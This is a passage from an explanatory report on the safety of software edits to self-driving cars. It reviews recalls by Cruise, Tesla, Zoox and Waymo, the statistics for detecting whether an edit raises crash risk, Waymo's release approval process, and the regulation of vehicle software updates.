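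Cruise changed the rule so that the car would have stayed still on 2 October. Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars but had already paused its driverless service. When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased operations and had no systems on public roads (NHTSA, *Automated Driving System*, 2025). The new rule therefore never had a long trial in driverless cars. Staying still more often could lead to more secondary crashes, especially in fast traffic, and Cruise's recall report gives no estimate of that risk.

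### Tesla's rolling stops and its withdrawn update

Tesla's rolling-stop recall concerned a behavior that its engineers had added on purpose. From October 2020, a test version of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, let cars roll through all-way stops, where every driver is supposed to stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists Tesla's seven conditions for a rolling stop. The driver had to have enabled the function, the junction had to be an all-way stop, and the car had to be moving at less than 5.6 mph. The car also had to detect no relevant moving vehicles near the junction and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car was meant to stop completely.

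Tesla's rolling-stop function had a more carefully defined scope than most overrides, and Tesla knew of no collisions linked to it in the 15 months before the recall. But several of the conditions for using it depended on the car detecting other people, and a full stop gives a car more time to detect someone it has missed. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said there were "no safety issues" with the function (Insurance Journal, 2022). After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla decided to disable it in 53,822 cars.

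Removing the rule may not have ended rolling stops permanently. When Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with FSD Beta a year later, the examples of unsafe behaviour at junctions again included "not coming to a complete stop", according to Fortune (2023). Tesla gave no cause in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, and wrote that certain manoeuvres in rare circumstances could infringe local traffic laws or customs. A policy trained on human driving could learn rolling stops without any rule that allows them, as Urmson warned, so deleting such a rule would not by itself guarantee full stops. Tesla's filing doesn't establish that this happened here.

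Another Tesla case began on 23 October 2021, when the company released the FSD Beta 10.3 update to a limited group of drivers. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), two of the car's chips could stop communicating when the car woke from a standby mode. The neural networks that process video then ran irregularly and could assign negative speeds to other vehicles. As a result, the car could give false collision warnings or brake unnecessarily.

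Drivers began reporting the problem the next morning. Within hours, Tesla had cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored older software, or did both. Switching off emergency braking is a crude override for false braking, because it also removes the braking that the car needs. By that evening, the engineers had reproduced the fault and found its cause. Tesla began sending out a corrected version on 25 October and turned the safety functions back on in cars that had installed it.

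Tesla's filing with NHTSA lists 39 customer reports that were, or might have been, related to the fault, and no known crashes. The permanent correction seems to have worked without side effects. Tesla could trigger the error at will and then check that the same steps no longer produced it, which the overpass engineers would not be able to do. There is less evidence about the safety of the stopgap. The recall covered only 11,728 cars, and some of them lacked emergency braking for about a day, so there might well have been no crashes even if those cars' crash risk had risen sharply.

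The correction also addressed only one cause of false braking. NHTSA opened its wider investigation into unexpected braking by Teslas about four months later.

### Zoox's correction of needless braking

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a problem much like the overpass car's. NHTSA began investigating in May 2024 after two Zoox vehicles braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists ran into them from behind. Two situations could cause this, one of which involved a motorcyclist. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) described the other, in which the vehicle might brake much harder than necessary if a traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk.

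Zoox changed the software, finished updating all its vehicles by 7 November 2024, and filed the recall the following March. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. The agency closed the investigation at the end of March 2025, citing data from Zoox that showed "a resolution of these hard braking incidents" after the update.

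This is the best evidence among these cases that engineers can reduce needless braking without an obvious increase in danger elsewhere. NHTSA analysed the hard-braking events and ended its investigation nearly five months after the update was completed. But the investigation covered only 258 vehicles, and the data came from the company. The cited improvement was in unwanted braking, and NHTSA's summary includes no separate test of whether the vehicles still braked early enough for cyclists and motorcyclists who were in danger. Failing to do so is the side effect that matters most, and the resulting harm could be too rare to appear in such a small fleet.

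Zoox later recalled its software for other faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes vehicles that could lose track of a person lying beside them and then start moving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers vehicles that crossed lane lines unnecessarily near junctions. In June 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, a Zoox vehicle drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke and braked hard while trying to steer away. That braking was a late response to a real emergency. There is no sign that the earlier braking correction caused any of these faults, so the original update appears to have succeeded.

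### Waymo's school-bus rule

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo's driverless cars began to slow or stop for such buses and then drive past them. The cause was an older feature that kept the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The feature had not caused this behaviour until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car correctly waiting for a school bus could identify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

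The old rule became dangerous even though no engineer had edited it, because the new predictions changed when it applied. This is the clearest real example here of a side effect outside the part that engineers changed, and it supports the earlier argument for reviewing every old override when engineers install a new network. It doesn't show that the new predictions were worse overall, since they might have been more accurate in most traffic and still have triggered this rule at the wrong time.

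Waymo found the cause in October and installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The cars now prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and knew of no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations.

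But the cars kept passing school buses. According to School Bus Fleet, Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place, and the Austin school district told NHTSA that five violations had occurred after that letter. The rollout took until 17 November, so some of those cars may not have had the correction yet. That can't explain incidents in 2026. Talk1370 reported that a Waymo passed a bus on 25 March while children were boarding.

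The dangerous behaviour may also have recurred for a reason other than the old conflict between the two priorities. In one Austin incident in January 2026, the car stopped and asked a remote human assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB found that the assistant wrongly replied "No", and the car then passed the bus. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, argued that the recall had not fully addressed the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. But the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the correction, and nearly a year had passed since.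 The violations could therefore have become much less frequent after the update, although the fact that they continued shows that Waymo had not solved the whole problem.

### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make its operations more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

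In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two possible reasons. The cars could fail to recognise a construction zone, or they could give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car might enter a closed lane because its software treated something in the open lane as the greater danger. Waymo updated the software to recognise the zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be inside one. It also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in these zones and gave remote staff more ways to help. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

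The cars later entered closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Around the same time, another Waymo tried to overtake police cars forming a rolling roadblock and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways, calling the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped its freeway trips nationwide and filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles.

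The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in the new recall. The published counts can't show whether the June update had made incursions rarer, because they do not include how far the cars drove on freeways. The update might have corrected the cars' behaviour at the construction zones seen in May but not at others, which would make it reliable but not general in the terms used for weight edits.

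Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy in late November, and its interim measure was a ban on freeway driving. This override has an unusually clear scope, because a map can identify a freeway far more reliably than a camera can distinguish every kind of closed lane. The ban should therefore prevent the unwanted behaviour almost completely. But it also moves some trips onto local streets, which have more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, so the total risk could change even if the cars drive there exactly as before.

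### Waymo's response to police directions

Waymo's other November recall concerned intersections where police or emergency workers were directing traffic by hand. Cars have to follow an officer's signals over the traffic lights and their usual rules, but also detect when those signals stop applying. Claims Journal reported that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers described the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

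This suggests that the car treated the officer's disappearance from view as the end of the instruction. If so, the override was correctly triggered but ended too soon. The same problem could affect a rule for the overpass car, whose radar might briefly lose a lorry behind another vehicle. Engineers could make the car remember the hazard for longer, but remembering it for too long would cause needless stops.

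Waymo completed the update on 6 November 2026, two weeks before it announced the recall. By early December, the cars had driven with the correction for about a month, too short a time to tell whether it will hold.

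## Whether an increase in accident risk could be detected

Crashes are rare, so a month of driving on the road provides little evidence of whether an edit has changed accident risk. Engineers can learn more before road use from paired replay, in which the original and edited policies drive the same simulated scenarios from the same starting positions.

### Counting repairs and new failures separately

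The average safety rate can rise even when an edit causes many new failures. In Guan and Li's test of their gated override, the share of scenarios that ended safely rose from 85.7% to 91.8%. The override repaired 117 scenarios and caused 13 new failures. An edit that repaired all 244 original failures and caused 140 new ones would have produced the same rise.

Average driving scores have the same weakness. Guan and Li's scores barely changed on the 1,464 originally safe scenarios, but seven of those drives could have dropped from a perfect 100 to zero and lowered the average by only about half a point.

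Pairing controls for differences in difficulty between scenarios, but not for randomness in the simulated traffic or the policy. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, starts each plan from random noise, so it could pass a scenario on one run and fail it on the next. Engineers can measure this randomness by running the original policy twice on the same scenarios and counting the "repairs" and "new failures" between runs.

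Paired replay is easier for an override with a gate, because the two policies should drive differently only in scenarios where the gate opens. Guan and Li's gate opened in about 287 of the 1,708 scenarios, so any difference in the other 1,421 would point to randomness or a software fault. Weight edits can change the output in any scene, so a difference could appear in any of the scenarios.

Thirteen new failures is also a small count, so the true rate among similar, originally safe scenarios could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%.

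### Weighting the counts by how often each situation occurs

A test set contains whatever scenarios its designers chose, so engineers have to weight the results by how common each type of situation is on the road. For each type $s$, let $w(s)$ be its share of driving, $q_s$ the original policy's failure rate, $r_s$ the share of those failures that the edit repairs, and $n_s$ the share of passes that it turns into failures. The overall change in the failure rate is

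$$\Delta = \sum_s w(s)\,\big[(1-q_s)\,n_s - q_s\,r_s\big]$$

The edit does net harm if $\Delta$ is positive. To turn $\Delta$ into a change in accident risk, engineers would also have to weight each failure by its severity. Guan and Li count a collision and a departure from the drivable area equally.

With only one type of situation, the edit breaks even when the two terms in the brackets are equal:

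$$q^* = \frac{n}{n+r} = \frac{0.0089}{0.0089 + 0.48} \approx 1.8\%$$

This is the earlier limit of about one failure in 55. If Guan and Li's rates carried over to the road, the override would do net harm to a policy that fails less often than this. The uncertainty about the 13 new failures alone means the limit could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. The original policy failed far more often than that in the test, but a policy fit for public roads should not fail that often.

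The rates would probably be different in ordinary traffic. Guan and Li's test set included many rare and hazardous scenarios, and even the ones that ended safely may have contained close calls. The gate opened far more often in the originally unsafe scenarios than in the safe ones, so it should open less often on an empty road, which would reduce new failures. The repair rate could rise or fall, because the failures that remain in ordinary traffic may be of a different kind.

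Suppose, for example, that one situation in 100 is like those in the test and that the original policy never fails in the other 99. In 10,000 situations, the override would then prevent about six more failures than it caused in the 100 hazardous ones. It would reduce failures overall only if it caused fewer than about six in the 9,900 ordinary ones. About 15% of the needless openings in the test led to a failure. At that rate, the gate could open in no more than about one ordinary situation in 250, compared with one in 17 of the originally safe test scenarios. The gate might well meet this standard, but Guan and Li's test doesn't show whether it does. To find out, engineers would have to run the gate on a large, unfiltered sample of ordinary driving.

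### When a test finds no new failures

A test with no new failures still leaves room for some risk. If the true chance of a new failure is $p$ per scenario, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent scenarios is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the "rule of three":

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 scenarios without a new failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate of new failures is below about 0.3%. Likewise, after a million miles without a crash, the crash rate could still be as high as about three per million miles at the same confidence level.

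*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the US research institute RAND, made this kind of calculation well known among developers. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have needed 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years of non-stop driving by 100 cars at 25 mph. Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in less than a year and a half, but the calculation holds only if the software stays the same throughout, and an edit changes it. Waymo still does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful one.

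Simulation can cover more miles, but an edit to an already good policy must meet a very strict standard. At Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a car would have one injury crash in about 18 million simulated scenarios, if each lasted 15 seconds at 20 mph. An edit that prevented 48% of those crashes would have to cause fewer than one new injury crash in about 37 million scenarios to reduce the total. By the rule of three, engineers would need to run about 110 million ordinary scenarios without a new injury crash to be confident of that.

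This is only about nine million simulated miles, so a large company could run the test, but trusting the result is harder. If the simulator misrepresented one dark lorry in a million, the error would matter at this scale, and running more scenarios in the same simulator would not reveal it.

### How many miles it takes to see a rise in crashes

On the road, engineers cannot put both policies in the same situation, so they have to compare crash rates. Let $\lambda_0$ be the crash rate per mile before the edit and $\lambda_1$ the rate after it. If crashes occur independently, each version has to drive about

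$$M = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,(\lambda_0 + \lambda_1)}{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)^2}$$

miles. The value $z_\alpha = 1.645$ allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (a one-sided test), and $z_\beta = 0.842$ gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise that is real. For a 10% rise, $\lambda_1 = 1.1\,\lambda_0$, and the formula reduces to about $1{,}300/\lambda_0$. With one crash per million miles, that is 1.3 billion miles for each version. Put differently, engineers would have to wait for about 1,300 crashes with the old software and 1,430 with the new.

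The latest crash rates, which Waymo published in September 2026, cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June. There is also an outside count. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. With these rates, the formula gives the following distances for each version:

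| Type of crash | Rate per million miles | To detect a 10% rise | To detect a 50% rise | To detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable (IIHS) | 1.28 | 1.0 billion | 48 million | 14 million |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 1.9 billion | 92 million | 28 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo) | 0.29 | 4.5 billion | 210 million | 64 million |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 130 billion | 6.2 billion | 1.9 billion |

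Waymo's cars drove 50.7 million miles in these cities between the end of March and the end of June. At that pace, it would take more than nine years to detect a 10% rise in injury crashes with an edited version of the software, but only about seven weeks to detect a doubling. A long record with the old software would reduce the miles needed with the new software by about half at best, but that record would mix many earlier releases. Waymo says it generally does not split its results by release because smaller samples would weaken the statistics.

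Waymo's figures show how much chance affects crash rates over a short period. Its previous update gave a rate of 0.71 injury crashes per million miles for all driving up to March. The two updates imply about 27 injury crashes in the following quarter, or 0.53 per million miles. The cars might have improved by about 25%, but with so few crashes, the true rate for those three months could have been anywhere between about 0.35 and 0.77, so it might also have risen slightly.

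Many crashes have little to do with the driving policy, which makes a harmful edit even harder to detect. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was caused by a mechanical failure, not the driving software. If the policy caused one injury crash in ten and an edit doubled those, total injury crashes would rise by only 10%, and engineers would need the 1.9 billion miles to detect the increase.

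Engineers can detect an increase in fewer miles by counting only one type of crash, if they know which type to expect. Waymo's cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. If an edit doubled only those, engineers could detect the change in about 57 million miles per version by counting front-to-rear crashes, instead of the roughly 100 million needed if they counted all injury crashes. But a side effect is often a failure nobody expected, and checking many crash types for any increase will produce false alarms.

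Published crash counts would also miss some of the harm from false braking. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If the overpass car stopped for a shadow and two vehicles behind it collided without reaching it, the comparison would not count the crash. The comparison also covers only surface streets, so it would exclude any crash caused by the overpass car braking on a motorway.

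### Hard braking, near misses and the override's own record

Near misses are more common than crashes, so a change in their rate can be detected over fewer miles. If a near miss occurred 100 times as often as a crash, engineers could detect a 10% rise after 13 million miles instead of 1.3 billion. Waymo, whose cars cover more than 4 million miles a week, would need about three weeks to test each version.

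The number of crashes depends on how many near misses occur and what share of them become crashes. Counting near misses is a good substitute for counting crashes only if the override leaves that share unchanged, and an override that affects braking may not. A policy that brakes later could have the same number of near misses but more crashes.

Hard braking would be a particularly poor measure for the overpass car, because the override is meant to reduce it. In the earlier invented example, where the override caused three crashes for each one it prevented, hard braking would fall sharply while crashes rose. The hard-braking data in NHTSA's Zoox investigation had the same limitation.

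Waymo uses near misses more carefully. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company predicts the collision rate of a new release. The company combines real crashes and near misses from testing and past driving with simulations of how those events could have gone differently. This can reveal a near miss that would have become a crash if the car had braked half a second later. The prediction still depends on how realistically the simulations represent other people's reactions.

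For an output override, engineers have a better measure than crashes or near misses. They can record each time the override acts and check what was on the road. The overpass override breaks even when one suppression in 600 involves a real hazard. By the rule of three, 1,800 suppressions without a real hazard would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 600 involve one. At the invented example's rate of 201 suppressions per million miles, collecting 1,800 would take about nine million miles. One of those 201 suppressions involved a real hazard, so engineers would expect to find about nine real hazards in the sample.

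Engineers would need roughly 240 million miles per version to detect the same harm from crash counts, even if all the added crashes caused injuries. The record of suppressions works so well because almost all the added risk begins with a suppression. Engineers could collect this record before release by running the override without letting it control the car, so that a wrong suppression would harm nobody. The method's main weakness is that reviewers must decide what was really there, and they could overlook the same lorry if they relied on the camera images that had misled the override.

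A weight edit leaves no such record. Engineers could run the original network alongside the edited one and log every large difference in output, but they would have to choose what counts as large. They would also see only the first difference in each situation, because just one of the networks would be driving.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo doesn't wait for crash statistics before it approves new software. Favarò and colleagues, who work at the company, list twelve criteria for approval. Several would be relevant to an edit like the one to the overpass car:

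| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | Whether the car avoids conflicts that others cause at least as well as a reference driver model, by group of scenarios |
| Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles by severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops and slowing, including near high-speed routes, and their estimated contribution to collisions |
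| High severity assessment | Performance in situations with a high potential for injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Field safety | New sources of risk on the road, with the power to suspend part or all of the service |

The other criteria cover areas such as cybersecurity, traffic rules and encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. The people responsible for each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation. A Safety Board then makes the final decision and sets how quickly the release spreads through the fleet, how many miles it may drive and where.

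The impeded-progress criterion covers false braking, and the collision criteria cover the missed hazards that an override might cause. Testing should therefore reveal an edit that reduces one problem but worsens the other, provided the scenarios include the right hazards. Comparing predicted collisions with those of earlier releases also tests whether a change has made things worse. But Waymo grades collision avoidance by groups of scenarios, so a new release can reach the passing score for a group even if it fails some scenarios that the old release passed.

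Favarò and colleagues do not publish the numerical targets, so outsiders cannot tell how large an increase in risk would block a release. They also say that nobody can yet combine all the sources of risk into one figure, and that the final decision rests on a qualitative judgement across the criteria. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked or restricted releases.

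A gradual rollout is more reliable at limiting harm than at detecting it. A fault that occurs once every 10,000 miles would appear about 100 times in the first million miles. The collision described in Cruise's recall, at the rate Cruise estimated, would have only a 1% to 10% chance of occurring in a million miles. The school-bus fault reached Waymo's fleet in August 2025, three months after the company published these criteria, so its approval process presumably missed the fault. The fault was common enough for monitoring to catch it within about two months.

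### What the rules require when software changes

In much of the world, a government authority must approve a vehicle model before its maker can sell it. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, applies this system of type approval to software updates. For each update, the manufacturer records the update's purpose, the functions it may affect and whether it changes how the vehicle meets the approved requirements. The manufacturer also confirms that the update has passed the company's own verification and validation, and assesses whether earlier test results still apply.

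These duties cover wired updates in a workshop as well as those sent over the air, according to the software company itemis. According to a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, a retrained AI system is a new version that must be validated and assessed again. A weight edit would presumably need the same, however few parameters it changed.

The regulation sets no limit on how much an update may raise crash risk. Its list of affected functions also depends on how well the engineers understand their system. Waymo's school-bus fault arose in an old rule that nobody had edited, so a manufacturer could fill in the record honestly and still leave out the function that goes wrong.

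The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and can usually release an update without federal permission. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days. NHTSA also requires operators of automated vehicles to report crashes, and these reports are the source of Waymo's published counts. Federal oversight of an edit therefore depends mostly on someone noticing a problem after release. Judging by the crash statistics, that could take a long time if the increase is small.

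New international rules for automated driving put more weight on what happens after release. UNECE's vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their simulations are credible, and monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). The credibility requirement matters for paired replay because replay results are only as reliable as the simulator that produces them.

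According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the rules rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. They do not set a single level of performance that every system must reach. A manufacturer can therefore present repaired scenarios, new failures and how often each occurs on the road, but the rules don't require this.

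The regulation for countries with type approval was not yet in force in early December 2026. Those countries have six months to object, and the United Nations received the text only on 28 July (United Nations, 2026). The details for updates were also unfinished in May, when a list of outstanding work summarised by GlobalAutoRegs still included "system updates and thresholds".
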